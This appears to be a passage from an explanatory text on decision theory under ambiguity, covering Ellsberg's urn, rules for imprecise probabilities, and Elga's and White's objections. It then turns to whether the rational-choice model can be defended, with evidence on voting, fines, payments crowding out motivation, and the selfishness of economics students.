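Someone who knows only that 30 of the 90 balls in Ellsberg's urn are red might represent her beliefs with a set of probability functions, one for every possible mix of black and yellow, from no black balls to 60. The table shows the lowest and highest expected winnings from each $100 bet, assuming that she values every dollar equally. The last column shows a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 0.6 on the lowest and 0.4 on the highest.

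| Bet | Lowest | Highest | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $66.67 | $26.67 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $100 | $60.00 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that people choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. This rule produces Ellsberg's pattern because a worst-case expected payoff of $33.33 beats $0 in the first choice, and $66.67 beats $33.33 in the second.

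A less pessimistic person can take a weighted average of the lowest and highest figures, an idea that *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) traces to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. If she puts a weight of 0.6 on the lowest figure, she still makes Ellsberg's choices. With equal weights she is indifferent in both choices, and with more weight on the highest figure she prefers the unknown odds.

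Both rules rank every pair of bets but violate independence. Under the worst-case rule, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are equally good, because each is worth $0 at worst. Independence implies that tossing a coin to decide between them is no better than having either. But the toss gives her a one in three chance of winning whatever the mix of black and yellow, so the rule values it at $33.33. Under the weighted rule, the toss raises the value from $26.67 to $33.33.

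Truman Bewley's rule, from 1986, keeps independence and gives up completeness. A person prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set, and she departs from the status quo only for something she prefers. Neither red nor black is better under every function, so she keeps whichever ticket she already holds. The nurse, whose records support any probability from 0.4 to 0.85, would stay at home. If there is no status quo, the rule allows either choice, so it permits Ellsberg's pattern but doesn't predict it.

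Bardier and colleagues suggest a rule that leaves fewer options unranked. One option beats another if it does at least as well in both the worst case and the best case, and better in one of them. For example, a $100 bet on black and a $90 bet on yellow are both worth $0 at worst, but at best the bet on black is worth $66.67 and the bet on yellow $60, so their rule ranks the bet on black higher. Bewley's rule leaves the two unranked, because the bet on yellow is better if the urn has few black balls.

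A set of probability functions can justify Ellsberg's pattern only if the belief itself is inexact. If a person has an exact probability for black but can't identify it by introspection, the set only lists candidates, and a rational person's choices should agree with the correct one. No single function favors both red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", so the set can't justify the pattern in that case. The philosopher Katie Steele makes this point in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007). She also notes that a set of probabilities makes the choices permissible without explaining why anyone would prefer them. Isaac Levi's explanation is that people break ties by looking for security. Steele finds this plausible, but argues that it departs further from expected utility than giving up completeness does.

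### Partly complete, partly transitive

Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied the opposite of Bewley's rule in 2011. Under this rule, a person ranks one option at least as high as another if its expected utility is at least as high under at least one of her probability functions. She can compare any two options, but her ranking isn't transitive. For example, she is indifferent between $100 on red and $100 on black, and between $100 on black and $90 on red, yet she prefers $100 on red to $90 on red.

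Some people may fall between these extremes. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, imagine a person with several selves, each with its own set of probability functions. She ranks one option at least as high as another if any one self does so by all of its functions. Such a person can break either axiom, depending on how her selves differ:

- If one self thinks the urn has 10 to 40 black balls and the other thinks it has 20 to 50, neither can rank a $100 bet on black against a sure $30. Completeness fails.
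- If the estimates are 10 to 20 and 40 to 50, the first self ranks a sure $25 above the bet, and the second ranks the bet above a sure $40. Transitivity would then put $25 above $40.

Nakamura and Yanagita ask how each fault can be repaired, using a second test that an option passes if every self has at least one function in its favor. For her ranking to be complete, a person must accept any comparison that passes either test. To satisfy a weak form of transitivity, and so avoid putting $25 above $40, she must accept only comparisons that pass both. If she wants both completeness and this form of transitivity, she has to average the two tests, and in either example she then values the bet on black at exactly $33.33.

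### Two bets that pay for certain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no sensible rule exists for acting on inexact beliefs. Suppose a woman's probability for rain tomorrow runs from 0.1 to 0.8, and she cares only about money. She knows that a bookmaker will offer her two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
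- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Her expected gain runs from −$5 to $12.50 on bet A and from −$7.50 to $10 on bet B. Under Bewley's rule, she must refuse each one, and many other rules allow her to refuse. But if she takes both, she wins $5 whatever the weather. Someone with an exact probability would never refuse both, because A is worth taking at any probability below 0.6 and B at any probability above 0.4.

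Elga considers several ways to defend inexact beliefs and rejects them. One is for the bettor to act as if her probability were the midpoint of her range, 0.45. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 for rain at exactly $45, a precision her evidence doesn't support. Another is that refusing bet A narrows her range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so she takes bet B. But by the same logic, putting on a rain poncho would have to make a person more confident of rain, though she has learned nothing about the weather.

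She could also refuse A and plan to take B. Elga answers that B has the same possible results whether or not she has refused A, and she cares only about those results. So taking B can't be rationally required in one case and optional in the other.

That last answer relies on separability, the principle that only what can still happen matters, which also underlies the money pump against unranked options. Anyone who thinks the young man may refuse to go back to the army for less than he gave up can also allow this woman to take bet A into account when she decides on the second bet. If the bookmaker offered both bets at once, taking both would be better than taking neither on every function in her set, so she couldn't refuse both even under Bewley's rule. She can miss the $5 only if she judges each bet in isolation.

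The worst-case rule avoids the problem without appealing to the past, as long as she looks ahead. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because it could be worth −$7.50, and get nothing. If she takes A, she will then take B, because the two together guarantee $5 while A alone could be worth −$5. So she takes both. Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out that a rule of this kind forbids refusing both bets, as did Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Elga (2012) accepts this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* but adds that the rule sometimes makes people pay to avoid relevant information.

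Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a rule for choosing may reasonably permit refusing both bets. They add that if his argument worked, it would also show that no two goods are incommensurable, since people who can't rank two careers face the same trouble over a series of choices. Many philosophers would find that too much to conclude from two bets. Elga offers no further argument that refusing both is irrational, and only asks readers to picture someone doing it. That person looks foolish for missing a certain $5, but the fault can be in how she chooses, even if her belief about the rain is reasonable.

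### A coin toss that blurs a belief

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White raised an objection to inexact beliefs themselves. In a version of his example with the nurse, a manager knows whether the hospital abroad is about to merge with another. The manager writes the true answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, then paints the coin so that the nurse can't tell which side is heads. He tosses it, and it lands showing "merger". Her probability for a merger runs from 0.1 to 0.8.

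Before she saw the coin, her probability for heads was exactly 0.5. The coin shows "merger" only if a merger is coming and it landed heads, or no merger is coming and it landed tails. Once she sees "merger", a function that gives the merger 0.8 also gives heads 0.8, and one that gives the merger 0.1 gives heads 0.1. Her probability for heads has spread from 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.8. If the coin had shown "no merger", the range would have been 0.2 to 0.9. Theorists call this widening dilation.

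White finds this absurd. The word on the coin seems to give her no evidence about how it landed, yet seeing it makes her belief inexact, even though that belief rested on a known chance. She also knows in advance that this will happen whatever the coin shows, so White thinks she should already have the inexact belief.

The encyclopedia's reply is that the word is irrelevant to the coin toss only if the probability of a merger is exactly 0.5. If she were sure of the merger, seeing "merger" would prove that the coin had landed heads. Her range for the merger leaves open how strongly the word counts as evidence, and in which direction. For each probability function in her set, the expected probability of heads also stays at 0.5. The function that gives the merger 0.8, for example, will give heads 0.8 if she sees "merger" and 0.2 if she sees "no merger", and the two words are equally likely.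 The two possible ranges for heads look alike, but any function that raises the probability of heads after one word lowers it after the other.

This explains how her range of probabilities can widen, but her choices are harder to defend. Suppose she can win $15 on heads or lose $10 on tails. Before she sees the coin, the bet is worth $2.50 to her. Afterwards, its lowest expected value is −$7.50 if the coin shows "merger" and −$5 if it shows "no merger", so under the worst-case rule she refuses the bet either way. She would therefore pay up to $2.50 to decide before she looks.

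### Reversed plans and unwanted information

People with exact probabilities never have a reason to avoid free information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good showed, roughly, that it can't lower the result they expect, since they can always ignore it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that avoiding information is one of several absurdities that follow from treating Ellsberg's choices as rational.

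Their example uses Ellsberg's urn. Someone draws a ball and will tell the player whether it is yellow. If it is, she wins $100. If it isn't, she names red or black and wins $100 if she is right. Planning to name black is equivalent to betting on "black or yellow", and planning to name red is equivalent to betting on "red or yellow". Under the worst-case rule, the first plan is worth $66.67 and the second $33.33, so she plans to name black.

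She then hears that the ball isn't yellow. If all 60 of the other balls are black, the chance of red is now one in three, and if none are, red is certain. So the chance of red runs from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black from 0 to 2/3. In the worst case red is better, so she abandons her plan and names red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find fault with every way of dealing with this:

- She may not see it coming. Suppose she holds a ticket on "red or yellow" and pays $1 to play this game instead, planning to name black. She ends up naming red, so she has what she started with, less $1, whatever the color.
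- She may see it coming and refuse to hear whether the ball is yellow, so that she can still bet on "black or yellow". She would pay up to $33.33 for this.
- She may stick to her plan. Suppose that yellow now pays only if she buys an extension before the draw. If it costs $30, she buys it, because $66.67 less $30 is more than the $33.33 that a bet on red is worth, and then she names black. If it costs $40, she doesn't buy it, and she names red. Once yellow is ruled out, the two situations differ only in money she has already spent.

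Al-Najjar and Weinstein count a choice as rational if a person wouldn't regret it once someone had explained its consequences, and they think these consequences would embarrass anyone. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), they explain Ellsberg's choices as a habit. Being wary of unknown odds makes sense when an opponent may have fixed them, and people stay wary in laboratories where nobody has. The experiment with an urn that nobody could rig doesn't refute this, because people can keep a habit after the reason for it is gone.

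In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that the results follow from a known trade-off. No theory can fully meet three aims at once: allowing any attitude to unknown odds, having people carry out the plans they prefer, and letting each choice depend only on what can still happen. Siniscalchi keeps the first and third, and has the player take her own later choices into account when she plans. He agrees that a player who fails to look ahead is irrational.

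On this account, the player who refuses to hear about yellow would be happy to hear about it if she could first commit herself to black. She refuses because the information would let her change her mind, so she weighs its value against the value of being committed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that commitment makes sense for a smoker who expects to be tempted, but nothing tempts this player. She would change her mind only because the worst case for red and the worst case for black come from different mixes of balls, and learning that yellow has been ruled out changes which worst case matters.

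Siniscalchi's best point is that a person who understands all this and still keeps her preferences has passed the test of embarrassment, and a theorist who would feel embarrassed is reporting a preference of his own. This defends people who think their choices through, but it doesn't show that the worst-case rule is good advice. A person who has to pay $33.33 to avoid acting on her own later judgment has some reason to look for another rule.

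### Inexact beliefs without aversion

The economist Klaus Nehring, in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that nobody has made a convincing case that ambiguity aversion is rational, but he keeps inexact beliefs in his theory. Like Bewley, he treats ambiguity as a gap in the ranking of options, so no plan reverses in the urn game. The player can't rank naming red against naming black either before or after she hears about yellow, because each probability function favors the same color both times.

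The drawback is that the ranking often doesn't determine what to do. Nehring thinks people can still choose well by looking for a choice they can defend without arbitrarily favoring one probability, and he illustrates this with Pascal's wager. His character Blaise thinks the probability that God exists could reasonably be anything up to 10 per cent. A religious life scores 9 if God exists and −1 if not, while a secular life scores −10 if God exists and 0 if not. At 10 per cent the religious life has the higher expected score, 0 against −1, and at zero the secular life does, also 0 against −1. Blaise therefore can't rank them, but he is drawn to religion because it offers greater hope.

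Now suppose there are 25 faiths, each with a jealous god, and Blaise has no more reason to believe in one than another. Following the right faith scores 9, following a wrong one scores −11, and a secular life scores −10 if one of the gods exists. Picking a faith at random has an expected score of −10.2 if one of the gods exists and −1 if none does. The secular life is better in both cases, at −10 and 0.

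Picking one faith instead would make sense only if its god had a probability of at least 5 per cent, and 25 gods can't all have that much. Since his evidence is the same for each, he would be acting on a hope he has no more reason to place in that god than in any other. Nehring concludes that he should choose the secular life.

This reasoning gets a definite answer from inexact beliefs without assuming the worst. But the choice then depends on which other options are available, as it does for Sen's guest, who leaves the last apple, and Nehring accepts that this breaks the usual consistency rules. The reasoning also needs some symmetry among the options, so it wouldn't help the nurse, who has only one post abroad to consider.

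### Missing probabilities and conflicting values

The nurse might be unable to rank her two posts even if she knew the exact odds. Suppose the post at home scores 0.6 but her chance of success abroad is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.85. She can't rank the posts because she is missing a probability. Now suppose she knows the chance is 0.7 but can't decide how much her parents' company matters to her, so the post at home could score anything from 0.5 to 0.8. She still can't rank them, this time because her values conflict.

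Levi held that indeterminate probabilities and unresolved value conflicts can each leave a rational person with more than one permissible ranking of her options. A set of paired probability and utility functions can represent either problem. An observer who saw only that a nurse wouldn't change her mind for an extra dollar couldn't tell which problem she had.

New evidence can fill in missing probabilities, but it may not settle a conflict between values. If someone counted the balls in Ellsberg's urn and found 20 black ones, everybody who wanted to win would prefer betting on red to betting on black. No similar evidence would help the young man choose between the army and the priesthood if he already knows what both careers are like. So it can be worth waiting or paying for records when probabilities are missing, but a person whose values conflict has to work out what she cares about or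 choose without an answer.

People often lack both exact probabilities and exact values. Suppose the nurse's chance of success is between 0.55 and 0.75 and the post at home scores between 0.5 and 0.7. If she learned that the chance was 0.75, she should go, because the post at home scores at most 0.7. If she learned that it was 0.6, she would still have to decide how much her parents' company is worth to her.

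## Can a model with false assumptions still be useful?

Some defenders of the rational-choice model accept that its three assumptions may be false and judge the model only by how accurate its forecasts are.

### Judging a theory by its predictions

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the American economist Milton Friedman answered critics who complained that economists assume people are selfish and calculating. He argued that no theory can be completely realistic, since a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the color of each trader's eyes. Economists leave out eye color and keep costs because costs make more difference to what traders do, and in his view they can learn this only by comparing predictions. Critics would therefore need a theory with other assumptions that predicts better over as wide a range of phenomena. He thought asking businessmen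 how they make decisions was about as useful as asking eighty-year-olds why they have lived so long.

Friedman's best-known example, which Evonomics reprints, is an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots by assuming that he knows the equations for the balls' paths and solves them instantly. The player doesn't do this, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't get much the same result some other way. Friedman thought that firms likewise behave as if they calculated how to maximise profit, because those that fall far short of the maximum lose money and shrink.

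Billiard players come to act as the model predicts through practice, and firms do so through competition. The nurse has neither, since she chooses a post abroad only once and no rival takes her place if she chooses badly. The as-if defence is therefore strongest for markets, where even fair-minded people can look selfish, and weaker for big decisions that people make only a few times.

Friedman accepted that a model may work for one problem and fail for another. He expected that treating cigarette firms as perfect competitors would predict broadly correctly how a tax would affect prices. The same model was wrong about the effect of price controls in the Second World War. Costs rose while the legal price did not, so perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes, but output increased substantially. Friedman thought this was because each firm wanted to keep its market share and protect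 its brand.

### Naming the real causes

Realists think a theory explains an event only if it identifies the event's cause, and the cigarette example supports their view. To explain why the competitive model failed in wartime, Friedman had to cite a motive that the model leaves out. He thought economists would have predicted the failure, but they could have done so only if they had some idea of the firms' real motives. A forecaster who knows only that a model has worked so far won't learn that it has stopped working until a forecast fails.

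In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki argues that Friedman's essay also contains a realist view. In one passage, Friedman asks whether assumptions are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose at hand", so their truth matters to him. Mäki also thinks the essay confuses incomplete theories, such as one that ignores eye color, with theories that are false of most people, such as one that says people care only about money.

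One remedy is to read an assumption as a claim that some factor is too weak to matter. "People are selfish" then means that concern for others makes no noticeable difference to the result in question. That is roughly true when nine people compete to have one person accept their offer, but false when one person decides alone how to divide $10 with another.

Mäki points out that nobody can test an assumption directly. To test whether preferences are transitive, a researcher has to derive a prediction about choices and check it. The dictator and ultimatum games tested the self-interest model's predictions in this way, so Friedman's argument that theories should be judged by their predictions doesn't protect the model from the results. An economist who dismisses those results has to explain why predictions about markets should count when predictions about these games don't.

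In *Useful Fiction or Miracle Maker* (2003), the political scientist Paul MacDonald described how rational-choice theorists switch between two views. On the first, rationality is a useful fiction that only has to produce good forecasts. On the second, people really do weigh costs and benefits, and this causes what they do. A theorist who holds the first view needs a good record of prediction and can't claim to have explained anything. A theorist who holds the second needs evidence about how people think. Someone who responds to evidence about motives by saying that the model is only meant to predict, and to a failed prediction by saying that it still reveals why people act, has met neither requirement.

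### Choices without motives

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, two Princeton economists, defended a stricter position in 2008 in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They were replying to neuroeconomists, who use brain scans and similar evidence to study economic decisions. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in the essay:

- Only evidence about people's choices can test an economic theory.
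- Two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.
- A theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximising of something.

If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, a brain scan showing that a dictator feels guilty can't refute a theory of her choices, because the theory doesn't mention guilt. Econlib (2006), discussing an early version of their paper, agrees that a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objects that they treat economics as a separate subject almost by definition. Noahpinion (2015) quotes their reason for using revealed preference: "economic data come in this form."

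Dietrich and List answer that the evidence a science can use grows over time, as it did when physicists learned to detect particles that had once been pure theory. A theory can also be about more than its evidence, as when archaeologists dig up pots to find out how people lived. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that neuroscience can't replace decision theory. They argue that beliefs and desires belong to the mind and that economists can study them without describing the brain. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, adds that standard economics already uses evidence besides choices, because parts of its content can't show up in any choice.

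The second claim is the hardest to defend. Suppose one parent collects her child from day care on time because she doesn't want to keep the staff waiting, and another because he hates awkward conversations at the door. Both have been on time every day for a year. If the center starts charging for lateness, the awkwardness may disappear while the staff still have to wait, so the two parents may behave differently. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that the two theories of motive did imply different choices under a charge. But they would then be conceding that a theory of motives can predict something that last year's choices can't.

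### Why does anyone vote?

Voting is a good test of the as-if defence because economists can state the prediction of the selfish model in advance. Anthony Downs raised the puzzle in 1957, and William Riker and Peter Ordeshook put it in a formula in 1968. A person votes if

pB + D > C,

where p is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is what she gains if her side wins, C is the cost of voting and D is the satisfaction of having voted.

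Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If voting takes $10 worth of her time and she gets no benefit from the act itself, she should vote only if her candidate's victory is worth at least $600 million to her, yet about 131 million people voted.

To explain why people vote, Riker and Ordeshook added a term, D, which includes the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen. Since pB, the expected benefit of changing the outcome, is almost nothing, the model explains voting almost entirely by D, which comes close to saying that people vote because they want to. The duty may be real, but adding it only after seeing the turnout redescribes voting in a way that no behavior could refute.

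A second remedy keeps the calculation but no longer assumes that voters are selfish. Suppose a voter thinks the better candidate would be worth $50 to each of 300 million Americans, or $15 billion, and she values a stranger's dollar at five cents. Then B is $750 million and pB is $12.50, which is more than the $10 cost. Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan developed this idea in 2007. It predicts that turnout won't collapse in large electorates, because with ten times as many voters, each has roughly a tenth of the chance of deciding the election, but ten times as many people benefit. American turnout is higher in national elections than in local ones. However, tens of millions of Americans also vote in states that one party is certain to win, where p is far smaller, so concern for others can't fully explain why people vote.

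Researchers can also test D by trying to change it. Before a Michigan primary in August 2006, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent letters to some of 180,000 households. Turnout was 29.7 per cent among people who got no letter. A letter reminding people of their civic duty raised turnout to 31.5 per cent, and one listing whether they and their neighbors had voted in past elections raised it to 37.8 per cent. So at least part of D is concern about what the neighbors might think.

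### A review of the record

In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), Green and Ian Shapiro had already reviewed rational-choice work on turnout, collective action, legislatures and party competition. They concluded that it had taught political scientists surprisingly little about how politics works. They found researchers who adjusted the model after seeing the facts, looked mainly for cases that confirmed it, or dropped a subject from its scope once it had failed there. They also found weak statistical work, but acknowledged some valuable research, including some on the US Congress.

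Replies to Green and Shapiro came quickly, many of them in a 1995 issue of the journal *Critical Review*. Dennis Chong objected that they named no other theory that did better across the same subjects. Comparing a theory with its alternatives is also Friedman's test. Bernard Grofman had argued in 1993 that political scientists should use the model to study changes in turnout, such as whether more people vote when a race is close or registration is easy, instead of asking why turnout isn't zero.

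Grofman's argument is good, but it defends only a narrower theory. A model that predicts the effect of a closer race may help a campaign decide where to send its volunteers, but it doesn't explain the behavior of most voters. Chong's reply depends on how broad the comparison between theories has to be. For turnout alone, an obvious rival is the rule that people who voted last time will vote again. That rule forecasts well but explains almost nothing, so anyone who finds it unsatisfying wants more from a theory than accurate predictions.

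### When the assumption becomes a policy

A forecaster who wrongly assumes that people are selfish may have no effect on them, but a government or business that bases its rules on the same assumption may change how people behave.

For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centers began charging parents ten shekels, a little under $3, for arriving ten or more minutes late. Lateness rose to about twice its earlier level. These six centers dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed high. The four centers that never had a fine saw no similar rise.

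Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the staff and started seeing it as a service with a price. Or they may have learned that the worst the center would do was charge them ten shekels, in which case purely selfish parents might have reacted the same way. The study covered only ten centers in one city, and the fine was low. A large enough fine might have reduced lateness. In another of their experiments, students answered 50 quiz questions. Those who earned nothing extra for a correct answer got about 28 right, those who earned a tenth of a shekel for each got 23, and those who earned a whole shekel got 35.

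Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a bigger effect in a survey published in 1997. In 1993 they interviewed 305 residents of the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen, a possible site for storing nuclear waste. When they asked whether people would accept the site, 50.8 per cent said yes. When they added that the Swiss parliament had decided to pay every resident between 2,500 and 7,500 francs a year, 24.6 per cent said yes. The amount made no significant difference, and only one person who had refused the first offer accepted a higher one.

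The offer might have made the site seem more dangerous, but few respondents said that it had. Many said they couldn't be bribed. However, they were answering an interviewer's question about a hypothetical offer, so they lost no money by refusing it.

Payments don't usually backfire like this. In a 2008 Swedish experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, an offer of about $7 reduced the share of women willing to become blood donors from 52 to 30 per cent but had no significant effect on men. When Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of real donations in 2013, 18 of 19 rewards had increased them. In 2021, another Swedish team found that paying people about $24 raised Covid vaccination by 4.2 percentage points, from 71.6 per cent. The selfish model correctly predicts the direction of most of these effects, but it fails in certain settings and doesn't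 predict which ones.

### Do economics students become selfish?

People who study the model might also come to behave as it assumes. In 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported that graduate students in economics contributed 20 per cent of their money in a public goods game, while other people contributed about half. Gerlach (2017) notes in *The games economists play* that the samples weren't strictly comparable and that one attempt to replicate the result failed, but that most later studies found economics students more selfish.

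Gerlach ran an experiment with 165 British undergraduates to look for the reason. Each student divided £12 with another. A third student could accept the division and keep £7, or pay £2 of that to divide the £12 again. Economics students offered £2.83 on average, while arts students offered £4.75 and science students £4.79. The economics students had a similar idea of a fair offer, and they mentioned fairness about as often as the others once Gerlach controlled for sex. But they expected lower offers from other people, which accounted for much of the gap.

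Gerlach tested the students only once, so the experiment can't show whether they learned to expect less of people or already did when they arrived. Studies that follow students over time mostly suggest that they already did. Frey and Stephan Meier used records from the University of Zurich, where students can give to two charitable funds each semester, and found that the less generous students gave less even before their first lecture. Daniele Girardi and colleagues tested students before and after intermediate microeconomics courses in the United States and found no discernible effect on their selfishness or their view of others. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose found that economics majors at the University of Washington gave less from the start, but that other students gave less after taking an economics course.

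Laboratory games may also exaggerate the difference between economics students and others. In 1996 Anthony Yezer and colleagues left stamped, addressed envelopes containing $10 in classrooms. Students returned 56 per cent of those left in economics classes and 31 per cent of those left in other classes.

### Designing for knaves

Someone who accepts this evidence can still argue that institutions should be built as if people were self-interested. David Hume wrote in 1741 that in designing a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He found it strange that this maxim could be "true in politics" but "false in fact", and explained that people who behave honorably in private will often do what their party wants. On this view, the assumption of self-interest is a safety margin, like designing a bridge for a heavier load than it is expected to carry.

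This is sound advice when a single knave can do great damage and the precaution costs little. One dishonest treasurer can empty a charity's account, and an honest one will hardly mind an annual audit. The comparison with a bridge fails when the precaution changes how honest people behave, since extra steel doesn't make the traffic heavier. Suppose ten of a day-care center's 100 parents will be late every day unless they have to pay, and the other 90 come on time out of consideration. A fine that stops all ten makes things worse if more than ten of the others start coming late every day because they now think it's acceptable.

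Policymakers can usually choose how to introduce a penalty as well as whether to have one. In 2002 Ireland put a charge of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags, and their use fell by more than 90 per cent. The economist Samuel Bowles compares this with the day-care centers in Haifa, where the fine was larger but lateness rose. The Irish government had run a publicity campaign about litter before it introduced the charge, so shoppers knew that it was meant to discourage them from using the bags, while the day-care centers gave parents no reason for the fine. That may not be the only difference between the two cases. But if shoppers cared only about money, the campaign would have added nothing to the effect of the charge.
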